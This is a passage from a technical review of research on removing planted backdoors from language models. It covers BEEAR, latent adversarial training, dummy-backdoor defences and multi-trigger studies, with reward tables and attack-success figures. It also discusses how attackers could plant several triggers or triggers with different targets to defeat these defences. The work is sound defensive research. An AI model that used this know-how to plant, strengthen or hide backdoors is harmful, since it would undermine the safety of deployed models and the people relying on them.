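The bound prevents the search from overwriting the prompt's hidden states, as BEEAR's objective allows. But the bound is the same in every direction, and hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. A change of a given length may be common in one direction and unlike anything that text produces in another. Sheshadri and colleagues call such a bound "arguably unnatural" for this reason. In a separate experiment on making a model forget the Harry Potter books, they rescaled the space to match this variation, and the model forgot less.

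The backdoor experiment perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 together, each with its own bound. In trials, perturbing several layers typically worked better than perturbing one, and four evenly spaced layers became the rule of thumb. Using several layers plausibly helps because a defender doesn't know at what depth a trigger takes effect, and a small change at layer 4 can grow as it passes through the later layers, while a change at layer 28 has few layers left in which to grow. Some of the improvement may also come from a larger total perturbation, since the search has four bounds to use instead of one.

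The search has a lot of freedom because it adjusts about 819,000 numbers for a 50-token prompt and starts again for each new prompt. BEEAR adjusts a fortieth as many, and the same values must work for all prompts.

### The experiment

The five models came from the trigger-finding competition described earlier, whose organisers had planted the backdoors through human-feedback training. For the defence, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models on a public preference dataset from Anthropic with separate parts for harmlessness and helpfulness. They ran 1,024 steps with batches of 16 examples, both with and without LAT.

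They also ran both treatments with proxy triggers, which were one competition team's approximate reconstructions of the real triggers. A reward model from the competition, trained to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones, scored the answers. Higher scores mean safer answers. The table gives mean rewards over five runs for the treatments without proxies. The last column is the reward without the trigger minus the reward with it, before and after LAT.

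| Backdoor | With trigger, before | With trigger, DPO | With trigger, DPO and LAT | Without trigger, before | Without trigger, DPO and LAT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.10 | −12.71 | 1.56 | 2.64 | 3.08 | 14.7 → 1.5 |
| Digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 2.16 | 4.33 | 15.1 → 1.7 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 1.48 | 3.92 | 8.4 → 1.1 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.36 | 3.95 | 8.0 → 3.9 |
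| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 1.33 | 4.01 | 11.4 → 1.5 |

DPO with LAT raised the average reward with the trigger from −9.3 to 1.9 across the five models. DPO alone produced only about 27% of that rise. In BEEAR's control experiment, ordinary fine-tuning achieved about 70% of the reduction in backdoor behavior. The two percentages are based on different measures, but the competition backdoors seem to have been harder to remove by ordinary training.

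DPO alone raised the reward with the trigger by almost six points in two of the models, so Sheshadri and colleagues understate its effect on those two when they describe the improvement as little or none. In the table, DPO's results for ILoveAppleJuice and GlobalWarmingIsReal! are both −4.343, although their standard errors differ. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, and it doesn't affect the LAT results.

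### How much of the backdoor was left

The gap between the last two rewards is the better measure of removal, because safety training raises rewards even when the trigger is absent. If training had removed the trigger's effect, the gap would be about zero. After LAT without proxies, it was 1.1 to 1.7 points in four models, or 10% to 13% of its original size. In ILoveAppleJuice it was 3.9 points, half its original size. The least certain gap, in CalatheaOrnata, is still about three times its standard error if the two rewards vary independently, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

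ILoveAppleJuice had the smallest gap before treatment, so a mild backdoor isn't necessarily easy to remove. Its trigger may have shifted the hidden states further than the bound allowed, or it may have worked through a part of them that the search rarely reached. Comparing the bound with the length of the triggers' shifts would have helped to separate these explanations, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not do this for any trigger.

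A less demanding test is whether the treated model with the trigger is at least as safe as the untreated model was without the trigger. Three of the five models pass this test, but CalatheaOrnata and ILoveAppleJuice fail.

Mean rewards also don't show how often the target behaviour appears. A mean of zero could come from answers that are all slightly evasive, or from a mixture of refusals and fully harmful answers. Suppose each ILoveAppleJuice answer with the trigger scored either 3.95 (the average without the trigger after treatment) or −4.59 (the average with the trigger before treatment). A mean of zero would then require 46% of the answers to score −4.59. The same calculation gives 10% for CalatheaOrnata. These percentages illustrate the problem but are not estimates of the attack success rate, since real scores take many values.

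Proxy triggers improved the LAT result in every model. The gap fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 points in four of them, and for SpyL4bb it was small enough to be noise. In ILoveAppleJuice it was still 3.4. Proxies probably help because they move the hidden states part of the way towards those that the real trigger causes, so the perturbation doesn't have to move them as far. But these proxies came from a public competition, and most defenders will have nothing comparable.

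Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesise that LAT removes the mechanisms behind a harmful behaviour more thoroughly than ordinary training. Their experiments on unlearning, or training a model to lose particular knowledge, give limited support. They took models that had unlearned information about dangerous biology and cyberattacks, and retrained them on just two examples. On average, this restored 75% of the lost performance in models trained without LAT and 60% in models trained with it. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it could evidently still be recovered. The researchers did not retrain the backdoored models in this way, so a backdoor that looks removed might return after a little fine-tuning.

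As with BEEAR, the treatment may also work by making the model generally harder to corrupt. Sheshadri and colleagues used LAT, together with perturbations at the input layer, on an ordinary Llama-3-8B model. Attacks that supply the opening of a compliant answer succeeded 49% of the time before treatment, 13.5% after refusal training and 7% after the combined treatment. The model had no planted backdoor, so this gain came from general hardening.

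They suggest that LAT can be a solution to the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*, but they tested it only on backdoors with a fixed string as the trigger and compliance with harmful requests as the target behaviour. They did not test a model that writes insecure code when the year changes.

### What the bound means for a guarantee

Unlike BEEAR, LAT has a stated limit on its perturbations, which can have length at most $\varepsilon$ at the chosen layers. If a trigger shifts the activations by more than this, the training gives no assurance about it, even if the search is perfect.

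The search is not perfect. Let $M_i$ be the highest training loss that any permitted perturbation can cause on prompt $x_i$, and let $\hat{M}_i$ be the loss under the perturbation that gradient descent finds. Then

$$\hat{M}_i \le M_i.$$

Training lowers $\hat{M}_i$, but a guarantee needs an upper limit on $M_i$, and this inequality gives only a lower limit. Training can also make the gradients uninformative, so that the search fails even though harmful perturbations remain. This problem is called gradient masking in research on image classifiers. After training, a defender can search again with more steps and from many random starting points, which may reveal a failure but can't prove that there is none.

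A larger $\varepsilon$ would cover longer trigger shifts, but it would also make the search harder and the training more damaging. The perturbations could reach more hidden states that no text produces, and perhaps the hidden states of harmless requests. If a perturbation can turn the states of a harmful request into those of a harmless one, the defence trains the model to favour refusal in a state where the helpfulness data train it to answer. The research on critical neurons mentioned earlier suggests that this conflict could arise in practice. It found that a trigger makes harmful requests look more like harmless ones inside the model, so a radius large enough to reach the triggered states may also come close to the harmless ones.

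Sheshadri and colleagues chose the bound by trying several values and found that its size mattered. A defender without the trigger can measure how much each value reduces the model's usefulness, but not how well it protects against the backdoor.

In the backdoor experiment, LAT mostly caused small drops in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The untreated models answered 46.4% of questions correctly, and after LAT without proxies they answered 45.7% to 46.0%. With proxies, however, the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model fell to 44.1%, 2.3 percentage points below DPO alone. This contradicts the paper's claim that LAT lowers performance by less than one point, although the result comes from a single model and may be due to chance. In the Llama-3 jailbreak experiment, the MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3% with LAT, while refusal training alone left it unchanged.

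### Coverage compared with a universal perturbation

Separate perturbations do not require a common direction. They can exactly match every trigger shift in the earlier example, where the shifts are at right angles to one another, as long as each shift is within the bound.

This advantage can be stated precisely. Write $\mathcal{L}_i(\delta)$ for the training loss on prompt $x_i$ under perturbation $\delta$. If both methods perturb the same layers and token positions under the same bound, then

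$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\delta) \;\le\; \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_i(\delta_i).$$

A model that withstands the worst separate perturbations therefore also withstands the worst shared one, but the reverse doesn't follow. In practice, though, the methods perturb different layers and positions, and BEEAR doesn't limit the size of its perturbation, so it could find a large uniform shift outside LAT's radius.

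Using a separate perturbation for each prompt also has a drawback. The search can exploit whatever peculiarity of a prompt most easily produces the harmful answer, even if no trigger would use it. A universal perturbation has to work on hundreds of requests, which rules out many of these peculiarities. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore suggest that universal perturbations might better target the main mechanisms behind bad behaviour, though they did not test this.

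Neither method fully reproduces what a trigger does to the input. In models of this kind, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and those before it, so a trigger at the end of a prompt leaves earlier hidden states unchanged and acts through its own tokens and any that follow. LAT perturbs the tokens already in the training prompt, which doesn't contain the trigger. To cover the trigger, it has to find changes at those positions that have the same effect on the answer. This may be another reason proxies helped, since they add tokens that the search can perturb.

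### Later tests

Few experiments since 2024 have tested targeted LAT on backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues published their study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, but it uses the same five backdoors, in models with fewer than ten billion parameters. They have released several of the treated models, so other researchers could count how often the target behaviour still appears, measure the trigger shifts and test whether brief retraining restores the backdoors.

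*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tests a different removal method, Locphylax, on triggers consisting of a word, a sentence or a paragraph. It reports average attack success rates of 5.9% for Mistral-7B, 2.9% for Llama-3-8B and 4.4% for Qwen-2.5-7B. These rates directly measure how often the backdoor still works, which LAT's mean rewards do not.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, warn that backdoor defences can change a model's answers to benign prompts and reduce its safety. They therefore measure how far the whole distribution of answers moves, a shift that a multiple-choice test could miss. Their own method estimates the backdoor's direction in the hidden states and edits the weights to suppress it, without further training. They report a 0% attack success rate on code-injection backdoors, but the method requires someone to have already identified a trigger.

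## Different triggers for the same behaviour

An attacker can plant several triggers in one model that all produce the same behaviour. This may help against BEEAR if the triggers shift the model's activations in many different directions, because one shared vector can't imitate all of those shifts. But every trigger must eventually lead to a state that produces the same behaviour. If the shifts have already converged at the layer the defender perturbs, extra triggers help the attacker very little.

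### Comparing two trigger shifts

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues measured this convergence in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (June 2026). They trained pairs of backdoors into the same model, using three types of trigger: an inserted nonsense string, a writing style and a sentence structure. Every trigger made the model comply with harmful requests.

Write $g(x,t)$ for the prompt $x$ with trigger $t$ applied, since a style rewrites the prompt instead of adding words to it. At each layer $\ell$, the researchers took the trigger shift at the last token and averaged it over a set $D$ of 50 prompts:

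$$\bar{s}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h_\ell(g(x,t)) - h_\ell(x)\big].$$

They then compared two triggers by the cosine similarity of their average shifts:

$$\mathrm{sim}_\ell(t_1,t_2) = \frac{\bar{s}_\ell(t_1)\cdot\bar{s}_\ell(t_2)}{\|\bar{s}_\ell(t_1)\|_2\,\|\bar{s}_\ell(t_2)\|_2}.$$

A similarity of 1 means that the average shifts point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type had similarities of 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different types, such as a nonsense string and a writing style, had similarities of 0.6 to 0.8, which is still far above chance for vectors of this size. In the early layers, the similarity varied with the type of trigger, which makes sense because those layers are still processing quite different text.

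A similarity of 0.6 is an angle of 53 degrees, which may not sound very close. For a shared perturbation, though, it makes a large difference. Suppose $k$ triggers have shifts of equal length, and every pair has cosine similarity $\rho$. The vector that lies equally close to all of them then has a similarity with each of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}.$$

With $\rho = 0$, the similarity is $1/\sqrt{k}$, as in the discussion of BEEAR, and eight triggers reduce it to 0.35. With $\rho = 0.6$, eight triggers reduce it only to 0.81, and no number of triggers can bring it below $\sqrt{0.6}$, or 0.77. At a similarity of 0.81, the shared vector still misses a part of each shift that is 59% as long as the shift itself, and we can't tell from the geometry whether the misbehaviour depends on that part.

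Averaging over prompts also makes the triggers' shifts look more similar than they are, much as the two-dimensional plots did for BEEAR. Suppose two triggers have the same average shift, but each individual shift also has an equally long part specific to its prompt and trigger. Their cosine similarity would be only 0.5 on a single prompt, but 0.98 after averaging over 50 prompts. Cosine similarity also ignores the shifts' length, which matters more than direction for targeted LAT, which limits the size of its perturbations.

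BEEAR usually works at layers 9 to 12 of 32, near the start of the range where the shifts converge. If shifts from different types of trigger are not yet close together at those layers, BEEAR would have less of a common direction to find than the figures for later layers suggest.

### Other explanations for the similarity

All these triggers make the model produce much the same text, so the shifts might be similar only because the model is about to write similar answers. Iwahana and colleagues raised this problem and ran two checks for it, both on Llama-3.1-8B with two nonsense strings as triggers.

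For the first, they looked for prompts on which the two triggers produced clearly different answers. Only 4 of 99 prompts qualified. On one of them, the first trigger produced a prose description and the second produced code. The researchers measured the shifts on each of the four prompts separately instead of on averages, and the shifts were still very similar in the middle and later layers. They treat this only as supporting evidence, which is reasonable with so few prompts.

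The second check added an ordinary jailbreak, a suffix optimised by gradient search to make the model comply. On 16 prompts, the suffix and both triggers produced nearly the same answer, but the two triggers shifted the hidden states in ways more similar to each other than to the suffix's shift. This bears on whether BEEAR finds the backdoor or merely hardens refusal. If a trigger only switched off refusal, a successful jailbreak should shift the hidden states in much the same way, so the result suggests that planted triggers share something more. However, the suffix also differs from the triggers in position and length, and both triggers were of the same type, so it remains unclear whether a style trigger and a nonsense-string trigger share anything beyond the loss of refusal.

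Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, give a different reason for caution. They also planted their own triggers beside an attacker's, and measured how much of one trigger's shift lay in the plane that best captured the other's. At the last layer, this overlap averaged 25% of the shift's squared length when the attacker's target behaviour was rudeness and 37% when it was refusing to answer. Taking square roots gives cosine similarities of roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

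They then swapped the attacker's trigger for something harmless and measured the overlap again. When the attacker's trigger was a sentence structure that caused refusals, the defender's trigger overlapped 39% with it and only 14% with a harmless paraphrase. When the attacker's trigger was an inserted nonsense word that caused rudeness, the defender's trigger overlapped 43% with it and 47% with a harmless nonsense word. Part of the similarity between inserted strings may therefore come from inserting something odd, whether or not it triggers anything.

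But the nonsense word used as a control may have partly set off the backdoor. In one of Iwahana and colleagues' Llama models, whose only trigger was a random string, the attack succeeded on 33% of prompts that contained a different nonsense word, which the model had not yet been trained on, compared with 5% of prompts with no trigger. This result makes the overlap harder to interpret, but it is also direct evidence that one backdoor can respond to several triggers of the same type.

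Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in models' weights in *Plato's Form*. They trained pairs of models from the same starting point, one with a backdoor and one without, and subtracted the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's. The differences were correlated across five types of trigger and four kinds of attack. Their defence builds a typical difference from a pool of such pairs and suppresses the matching part of a suspect model's weights, which brought attack success below 10%. The correlated weight changes make it less likely that each backdoor is a separate mechanism, though they don't prove that different triggers shift the hidden states in similar ways.

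### Planting a backdoor to remove another

If different triggers lead to similar shifts, a defender could use a known trigger in place of an unknown one. Iwahana and colleagues base their "dummy backdoor" defence on this idea. A defender who has received a finished model applies it in two steps.

1. The defender picks a trigger and fine-tunes the suspect model to comply with harmful requests that contain it. The training also includes harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't lose its safety training altogether.
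2. The defender fine-tunes the model again on harmful requests $x_i$ with the dummy trigger $t_d$, now paired with refusals $\hat{y}_i$:

$$\theta' = \arg\min_\theta -\sum_i \log p_\theta\big(\hat{y}_i \mid g(x_i,t_d)\big).$$

The defender doesn't search for the unknown trigger, use examples of it in the second step, or optimise a perturbation. The dummy trigger is real text, so it changes the hidden states at every layer and every token position it can reach, whereas BEEAR and LAT require the defender to choose where to add their vectors. The two steps took less than nine minutes in total on a single GPU.

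The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with a nonsense word as the dummy trigger. Across the three models and three types of unknown trigger, the attack success rate started between 55% and 93% and fell to between 0% and 7%. Using a style or a sentence structure as the dummy trigger worked about as well. The dummy trigger therefore didn't need to be the same type as the unknown one, which is consistent with the similarities across types.

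They also tested other defences on Llama-3.1-8B, each on a model with one unknown backdoor. The table gives attack success with the trigger present, with a usefulness score based on MT-Bench in brackets.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Refusal training | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense string | 83.8% (5.30) | 57.6% (5.40) | 8.1% (1.59) | 1.0% (5.44) |
| Writing style | 92.9% (5.21) | 87.9% (5.44) | 58.6% (4.74) | 7.1% (5.42) |
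| Sentence structure | 77.8% (5.04) | 24.2% (5.32) | 16.2% (4.56) | 2.0% (5.19) |

Refusal training, which is fine-tuning on harmful requests and refusals with no trigger in the prompt, accounts for much of the improvement on the sentence-structure trigger but hardly any on the style trigger. Most of the dummy backdoor's effect on the style trigger must therefore come from including a trigger in the training prompts. Pruning, 4-bit quantization and a consistency-training method called CROW did much worse than BEEAR, leaving attack success between 69% and 92%.

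BEEAR's usefulness score of 1.59 is surprisingly low, given that MT-Bench scores rose in the tests by Zeng and colleagues. The loss of usefulness probably also explains part of BEEAR's success on the nonsense string. Iwahana and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, so a model that produced gibberish would have had a high attack success rate. A low rate together with very low usefulness looks more like a model that refuses almost everything. Iwahana and colleagues used the official BEEAR code, with the perturbation at layer 10, but generally did not tune settings and ran each experiment once. A defender who followed Zeng and colleagues' advice to watch the MT-Bench score would have noticed the damage, so the result may reflect a poor configuration rather than BEEAR's typical effect on Llama-3.1.

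The dummy backdoor lowered Mistral's usefulness score by about half a point for each of the three triggers. With the nonsense string, the score fell from 4.63 to 4.04. Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial degradation overall, which is fair for Llama and Qwen but understates Mistral's decline.

### Why did BEEAR fail on the writing style?

The model with the Shakespearean-style trigger had no other triggers, so the number of triggers can't explain BEEAR's poor result on it. BEEAR may have done poorly because it perturbs only the last few token positions, while a style changes words throughout the prompt and so affects later layers through many positions. Or BEEAR's search may have found a general way to switch off refusal, while the style worked differently.

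The style triggers may also have been partly ordinary jailbreaks. Iwahana and colleagues used a biblical style as a dummy trigger in some tests and measured its effect before planting it. In nine models that carried other backdoors, biblical rewriting alone produced answers without a refusal on 72% to 86% of the harmful requests, compared with 2% to 23% when there was no trigger. Perhaps the rewriting disguised the requests, or garbled them so badly that the models detected nothing to refuse. Some of the 59% that BEEAR left may have the same cause, and running the Shakespearean requests through a model with no backdoor would show how much.

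### Several unknown triggers at once

Iwahana and colleagues also planted three triggers for the same behaviour in one model (a nonsense string, a style and a sentence structure) and removed them with a single dummy trigger. Before removal, the triggers produced the behaviour on 57% to 96% of prompts across the three models tested. Afterwards, none did so on more than about 4%, and usefulness scores rose slightly. This is the most direct evidence that adding triggers doesn't by itself defeat a defence that targets one shared mechanism.

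However, the test favoured the defender, who trained the model on possibly poisoned data and mixed in the dummy examples during the same run. Learning all the backdoors together may encourage a model to use one mechanism for all of them. A defender who downloads a finished model can plant the dummy only afterwards, and the researchers tested that case with just one unknown trigger at a time. They also did not run BEEAR or targeted LAT on the model with three triggers, so the result supports the idea behind a universal perturbation but does not test one.

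The extra triggers also seem to have made the backdoor easier to notice. Models with three unknown triggers and the dummy complied with 14%, 42% and 23% of harmful requests that contained no trigger. For models with one unknown trigger and the dummy, trained in the same way, this false-trigger rate was between 2% and 19%. A backdoored model that complies with 42% of harmful requests without a trigger would fail ordinary safety tests.

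Another test used an unknown trigger with two parts placed in different positions in the prompt. Attack success fell to 1% or less in all three models, from 66%, 49% and 32%. The starting rates were low, particularly for Mistral, and both parts were fixed strings, so this is a mild version of a spread-out trigger.

Older removal methods have a mixed record against several triggers. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) tested a method on a sentiment classifier in which three or five triggers led to the same wrong label. With three, attack success fell from 100% to 8% for an inserted word and 14% for an inserted sentence. With five, it fell to 6% for the word but only to 25% for the sentence. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024), a study of image classifiers, reports that none of four removal methods fully removed multiple triggers, and that all four made the models less accurate on clean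 images. These failures show that several triggers can be hard to remove, but not that they would defeat BEEAR or LAT, because none of the methods tested perturbs hidden states until the model misbehaves, as BEEAR and LAT do.

### Do triggers interfere with or strengthen one another?

An attacker would gain little from extra triggers if they interfered with each other. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, tested this on three text-classification models of two to three billion parameters, where every trigger led to the same wrong label. With three triggers in one model, each trigger's attack success rate stayed within two percentage points of its rate alone. One trigger, for example, had a rate of 89.5% on its own and 88.2% alongside the others. A phrase that was not a trigger produced the wrong label about 20%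 of the time, so the baseline for these rates is about 20%.

When a model learned several triggers with similar words, the full triggers worked only slightly better, but fragments of them worked much better. In Llama-3.2-3B, one half of a trigger succeeded 43% of the time when the model had learned only that trigger, 71% when it had also learned similar triggers, and 43% when the other triggers were less similar. When 20 other tokens separated the two halves of the trigger, attack success was 44% for the trigger alone, 86% with similar triggers and 46% with less similar ones.

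The researchers take the lack of interference as a sign that triggers occupy distinct regions of the model's internal space, and the strengthening as a sign that similar triggers share a representation. These interpretations don't fit together easily, though the first could be true of dissimilar triggers and the second of similar ones. The experiments measured neither. "Similar" here refers to the word vectors at the model's input, before any layer has processed them. Triggers whose input vectors are far apart can still produce the same shift in the middle layers, as the nonsense strings and writing styles did in Iwahana and colleagues' models. And if the triggers all lead to the same label, one would expect no interference whether they share a mechanism or occupy distinct regions.

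A backdoor that responds to half a trigger, or to a trigger with extra words in the middle, gives a defender's trigger search more ways to succeed. But a filter that looks for the exact phrase will miss many inputs that activate it.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues also tried to repair the poisoned models by resetting chosen parts to their weights from before fine-tuning, then retraining those parts on the same data without the poisoned examples. In Llama-3.2-3B, where the triggers had succeeded 90% of the time on average, retraining the whole model lowered the rate to 22.6%, close to the floor. Retraining only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold about two thirds of the parameters, lowered it to 26.8%. Retraining only the input word vectors lowered it only to 86.6%. The pattern was the same in Qwen and Gemma.

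This is closer to training the model again than to removing a backdoor. It requires the original weights and clean data, and the defenders described earlier have at most the clean data. The repair did not work well when the researchers did not reset the weights first, which fits the earlier finding that ordinary retraining can leave a backdoor in place.

The repair also roughly indicates where the triggers take effect. Retraining the feed-forward parts of layers 0 to 20 left attack success at 34.5%, while retraining those of layers 7 to 27 left it at 49.3%. Both ranges include layers 7 to 20, so the difference comes from retraining the first seven layers being more effective than retraining the last seven. Much of the trigger recognition apparently happens in the early layers. This is consistent with shifts that differ in the early layers and converge later, although the experiment did not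 measure shifts.

### How much the defender has to know

The dummy backdoor method depends on the defender guessing the target behaviour. Iwahana and colleagues tested what happens when the guess is wrong. Their dummy made the model begin its answers to harmless prompts with an insult, while the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests. Training removed the dummy almost completely, but the unknown backdoor's success rate went from 80% to 62% in Llama, from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and from 83% to 84% in Mistral.

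The test supports their conclusion that backdoors share a mechanism only when they share a task, but it changed two things at once. When the dummy backdoor matched the unknown one, the removal step also trained the model to refuse harmful requests, which helps against this kind of backdoor in any case. The removal step for mismatched dummies contained no harmful requests or refusals.

Two similar defences did work with a mismatched target. *Backdoor Collapse* planted triggers that led to a neutral phrase, and claims to need no knowledge of the attacker's trigger or target. Its plots show the planted and unknown triggers clustering in the final layer, with a less regular pattern in the middle layers, where BEEAR and LAT mainly operate. Kim and Lee planted triggers that led to strings of random words. Their defence brought attack success below 4% in all 32 combinations of four trigger types,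 two target behaviours and four models.

The common factor between these two defences and the successful dummy backdoors may be that the defender used the same kind of prompts as the attacker. Kim and Lee's attackers wanted rude answers or refusals to ordinary instructions, and the defence also trained on ordinary instructions. The main experiments in *Backdoor Collapse* used the same sentiment task for the attack and the defence. In the failed test, the dummy backdoor produced an insult in response to harmless prompts, while the unknown backdoor affected harmful ones. Perhaps the defender needs to know which prompts the backdoor affects, but not exactly how it changes the responses. To test this, a defender could plant a dummy backdoor that produces random words in response to harmful requests, then train the model to refuse those requests again.

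Iwahana and colleagues suggest that a defender who doesn't know the task could plant several dummies for different tasks and remove them together. Kim and Lee's results show that this could make some attacks more successful. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, planting four triggers cut the success rate of every type of attack to 0.5% or less, but planting six left it between 39% and 97%. When the attacker's trigger was an inserted nonsense word, the attack succeeded 79% of the time with six planted triggers, compared with 7% with no defence. Kim and Lee think the model had learned to respond oddly to anything odd in the prompt.

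When many triggers all lead to compliance with harmful requests, their average shifts largely converge by the middle layers, and removing one trigger can remove others that the defender has never seen. Most of the evidence comes from models with seven or eight billion parameters. Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar removal results, with attack success at 3% or less, but only with one unknown trigger at a time and a defender who controlled the training. Each test used 99 harmful requests and a single run, so even if no attack succeeded, the true success rate could be about 3%. The dummy backdoor also removed triggers that made a model insult the user or get arithmetic problems wrong, again using a dummy for the same task as the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies the harder case for a shared direction, in which eight triggers lead to eight different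 behaviours.

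## Eight triggers with eight different behaviours in one model

Training several triggers to produce the same behaviour can cause their shifts to converge. An attacker can remove this cause by giving each trigger its own target. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (June 2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues planted eight backdoors with eight different targets in one model, trained the model to ignore one trigger, and measured whether the other seven still worked.

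### Removing one backdoor at a time

The researchers used a small and a large model from each of three families: Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon, the family that includes the French-switching models described at the start. All six have between one and eight billion parameters. The eight backdoors form four classes:

- language: the model continues an English text in French or in German;
- sentiment: it describes something clearly positive or clearly negative;
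- fixed sentence: it writes "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE";
- letter case: it writes only in capitals or only in lower case.

Each trigger is a sequence of three unusual words. To measure attack success, the researchers added a trigger to 1,000 web texts kept out of training and had the model generate 25 more tokens. Simple programs checked the language, the letter case or the exact sentence, and a classifier labelled the sentiment.

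To remove a backdoor, the researchers continued training the model on ordinary web text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples and left the rest of the text unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. The other seven triggers did not appear in this training data.

Further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor by itself, as it did in BEEAR's control experiment. The researchers therefore ran a control with the same kind of text but no triggers. Attack success rates didn't change, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the drops in the other runs. General damage to the models can't explain them either, because the treated models scored within about a point of the control on three standard benchmarks, except for some versions of the smallest Llama, which scored two points higher on one test.

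### Which backdoors disappeared together

The clearest results come from Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the Bob backdoor left the French one almost intact. Most of these effects ran in both directions, so removing a language backdoor also weakened the letter-case ones.

The fixed-sentence backdoors, Bob and Alice, behaved differently. They still worked nearly 100% of the time on average after backdoors from other classes were removed, even though one wrong letter in the sentence would have counted as a failure. But removing a fixed sentence had some effect on the other classes. Within the class, the effect of removing Bob on Alice differed in size from the effect of removing Alice on Bob. Bouger and colleagues suggest that the fixed sentences may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism, so that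 removing one disturbs parts of the model that other backdoors use, while removing the others doesn't disturb enough of that mechanism to disable it. The models may also have learned these two backdoors more thoroughly, since the same few tokens followed the trigger every time.

This result is evidence against an idea from the research on planted dummy backdoors, that a defender may only need to know which prompts a backdoor affects. All eight backdoors act on the same ordinary web text and have triggers of the same form. If shared prompts were enough, removing any one of them should also have removed Bob and Alice.

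The letter-case results need some care because five of the six models learned at least one of the two letter-case backdoors only weakly, and a weak backdoor may be easier to lose as a side effect. Only Llama-3.1-8B learned all eight backdoors properly, so its results deserve the most weight.

In the Gaperon models, the French and German backdoors date from pretraining, and the researchers added the other six later. In the larger model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors. Removing one backdoor can therefore weaken or remove another that entered the model at a different stage. Backdoors also enter at different stages when a defender plants one in a model that an attacker has already poisoned.

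Part of the transfer may come from the triggers rather than the targets. A model that learns to ignore one sequence of three odd words might learn to ignore such sequences in general. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this, and ran one test with a string of emoji as the trigger for positive sentiment. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the limited transfer to the pair of behaviours they chose, because French and positive sentiment affect each other less than French and letter case do. The test therefore doesn't show how much the shared form of the triggers matters.

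The amount of transfer also depends on how hard the defender trains. In further runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the other backdoors weakened more when the trigger appeared in a larger share of the training text and when the learning rate was higher. Two backdoors that seem independent after a gentle repair might turn out to be linked after a stronger one.

### Comparing what two removals change

To explain why some repairs spread, the researchers compared what each one did inside the model. They looked at every attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, and at every feed-forward block. Write $a_0^m(x)$ for the output of component $m$ at the last token of text $x$ before the removal, and $a_b^m(x)$ for its output after the removal of backdoor $b$. The change is

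$$d_b^m(x) = 1 - \cos\big(a_0^m(x),\, a_b^m(x)\big).$$

Averaging over a set of texts $D$ gives one number $\bar d_b^m(D)$ for each component, and all these numbers together are a profile of the removal. The cross activation shift distance (CASD) between two removals $i$ and $j$ adds up the differences between their profiles:

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j}(D) = \sum_m \big|\bar d_i^m(D) - \bar d_j^m(D)\big|.$$

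The "shift" in this name is a change caused by training, not a trigger shift.

Suppose a model had only three components, and removing the French backdoor changed them by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 on texts with the French trigger. If removing German changed them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 on the same texts, the distance would be 0.2. If removing Bob changed them by 0, 0.1 and 0.1, the distance would be 0.8. The hypothesis is that removing German is more likely than removing Bob to suppress the French backdoor, because its distance is smaller.

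In Llama-3.1-8B, the removals that suppressed the French backdoor did end closer to French's own removal, at a distance below 300, and the unsuccessful ones stayed further away. The relationship looks like a threshold. During training, the French backdoor kept working until the distance reached a critical value, and then its success rate fell sharply. This value differs between backdoors and models, so the 300 figure does not generalise.

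Bouger and colleagues measured the relationship between distance and remaining attack success with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the results in the same order. For each model, the table gives their pooled correlation, along with the average and range of the separate correlations for each backdoor.

| Model | Pooled | Average per backdoor | Lowest to highest | Weakly learned backdoors |
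|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.88 | 0.66 | −0.03 to 0.96 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.82 to 0.98 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.07 to 0.97 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.74 to 0.98 | 1 |
| Gaperon-1B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.35 to 0.87 | 3 |
| Gaperon-8B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.37 to 0.88 | 1 |

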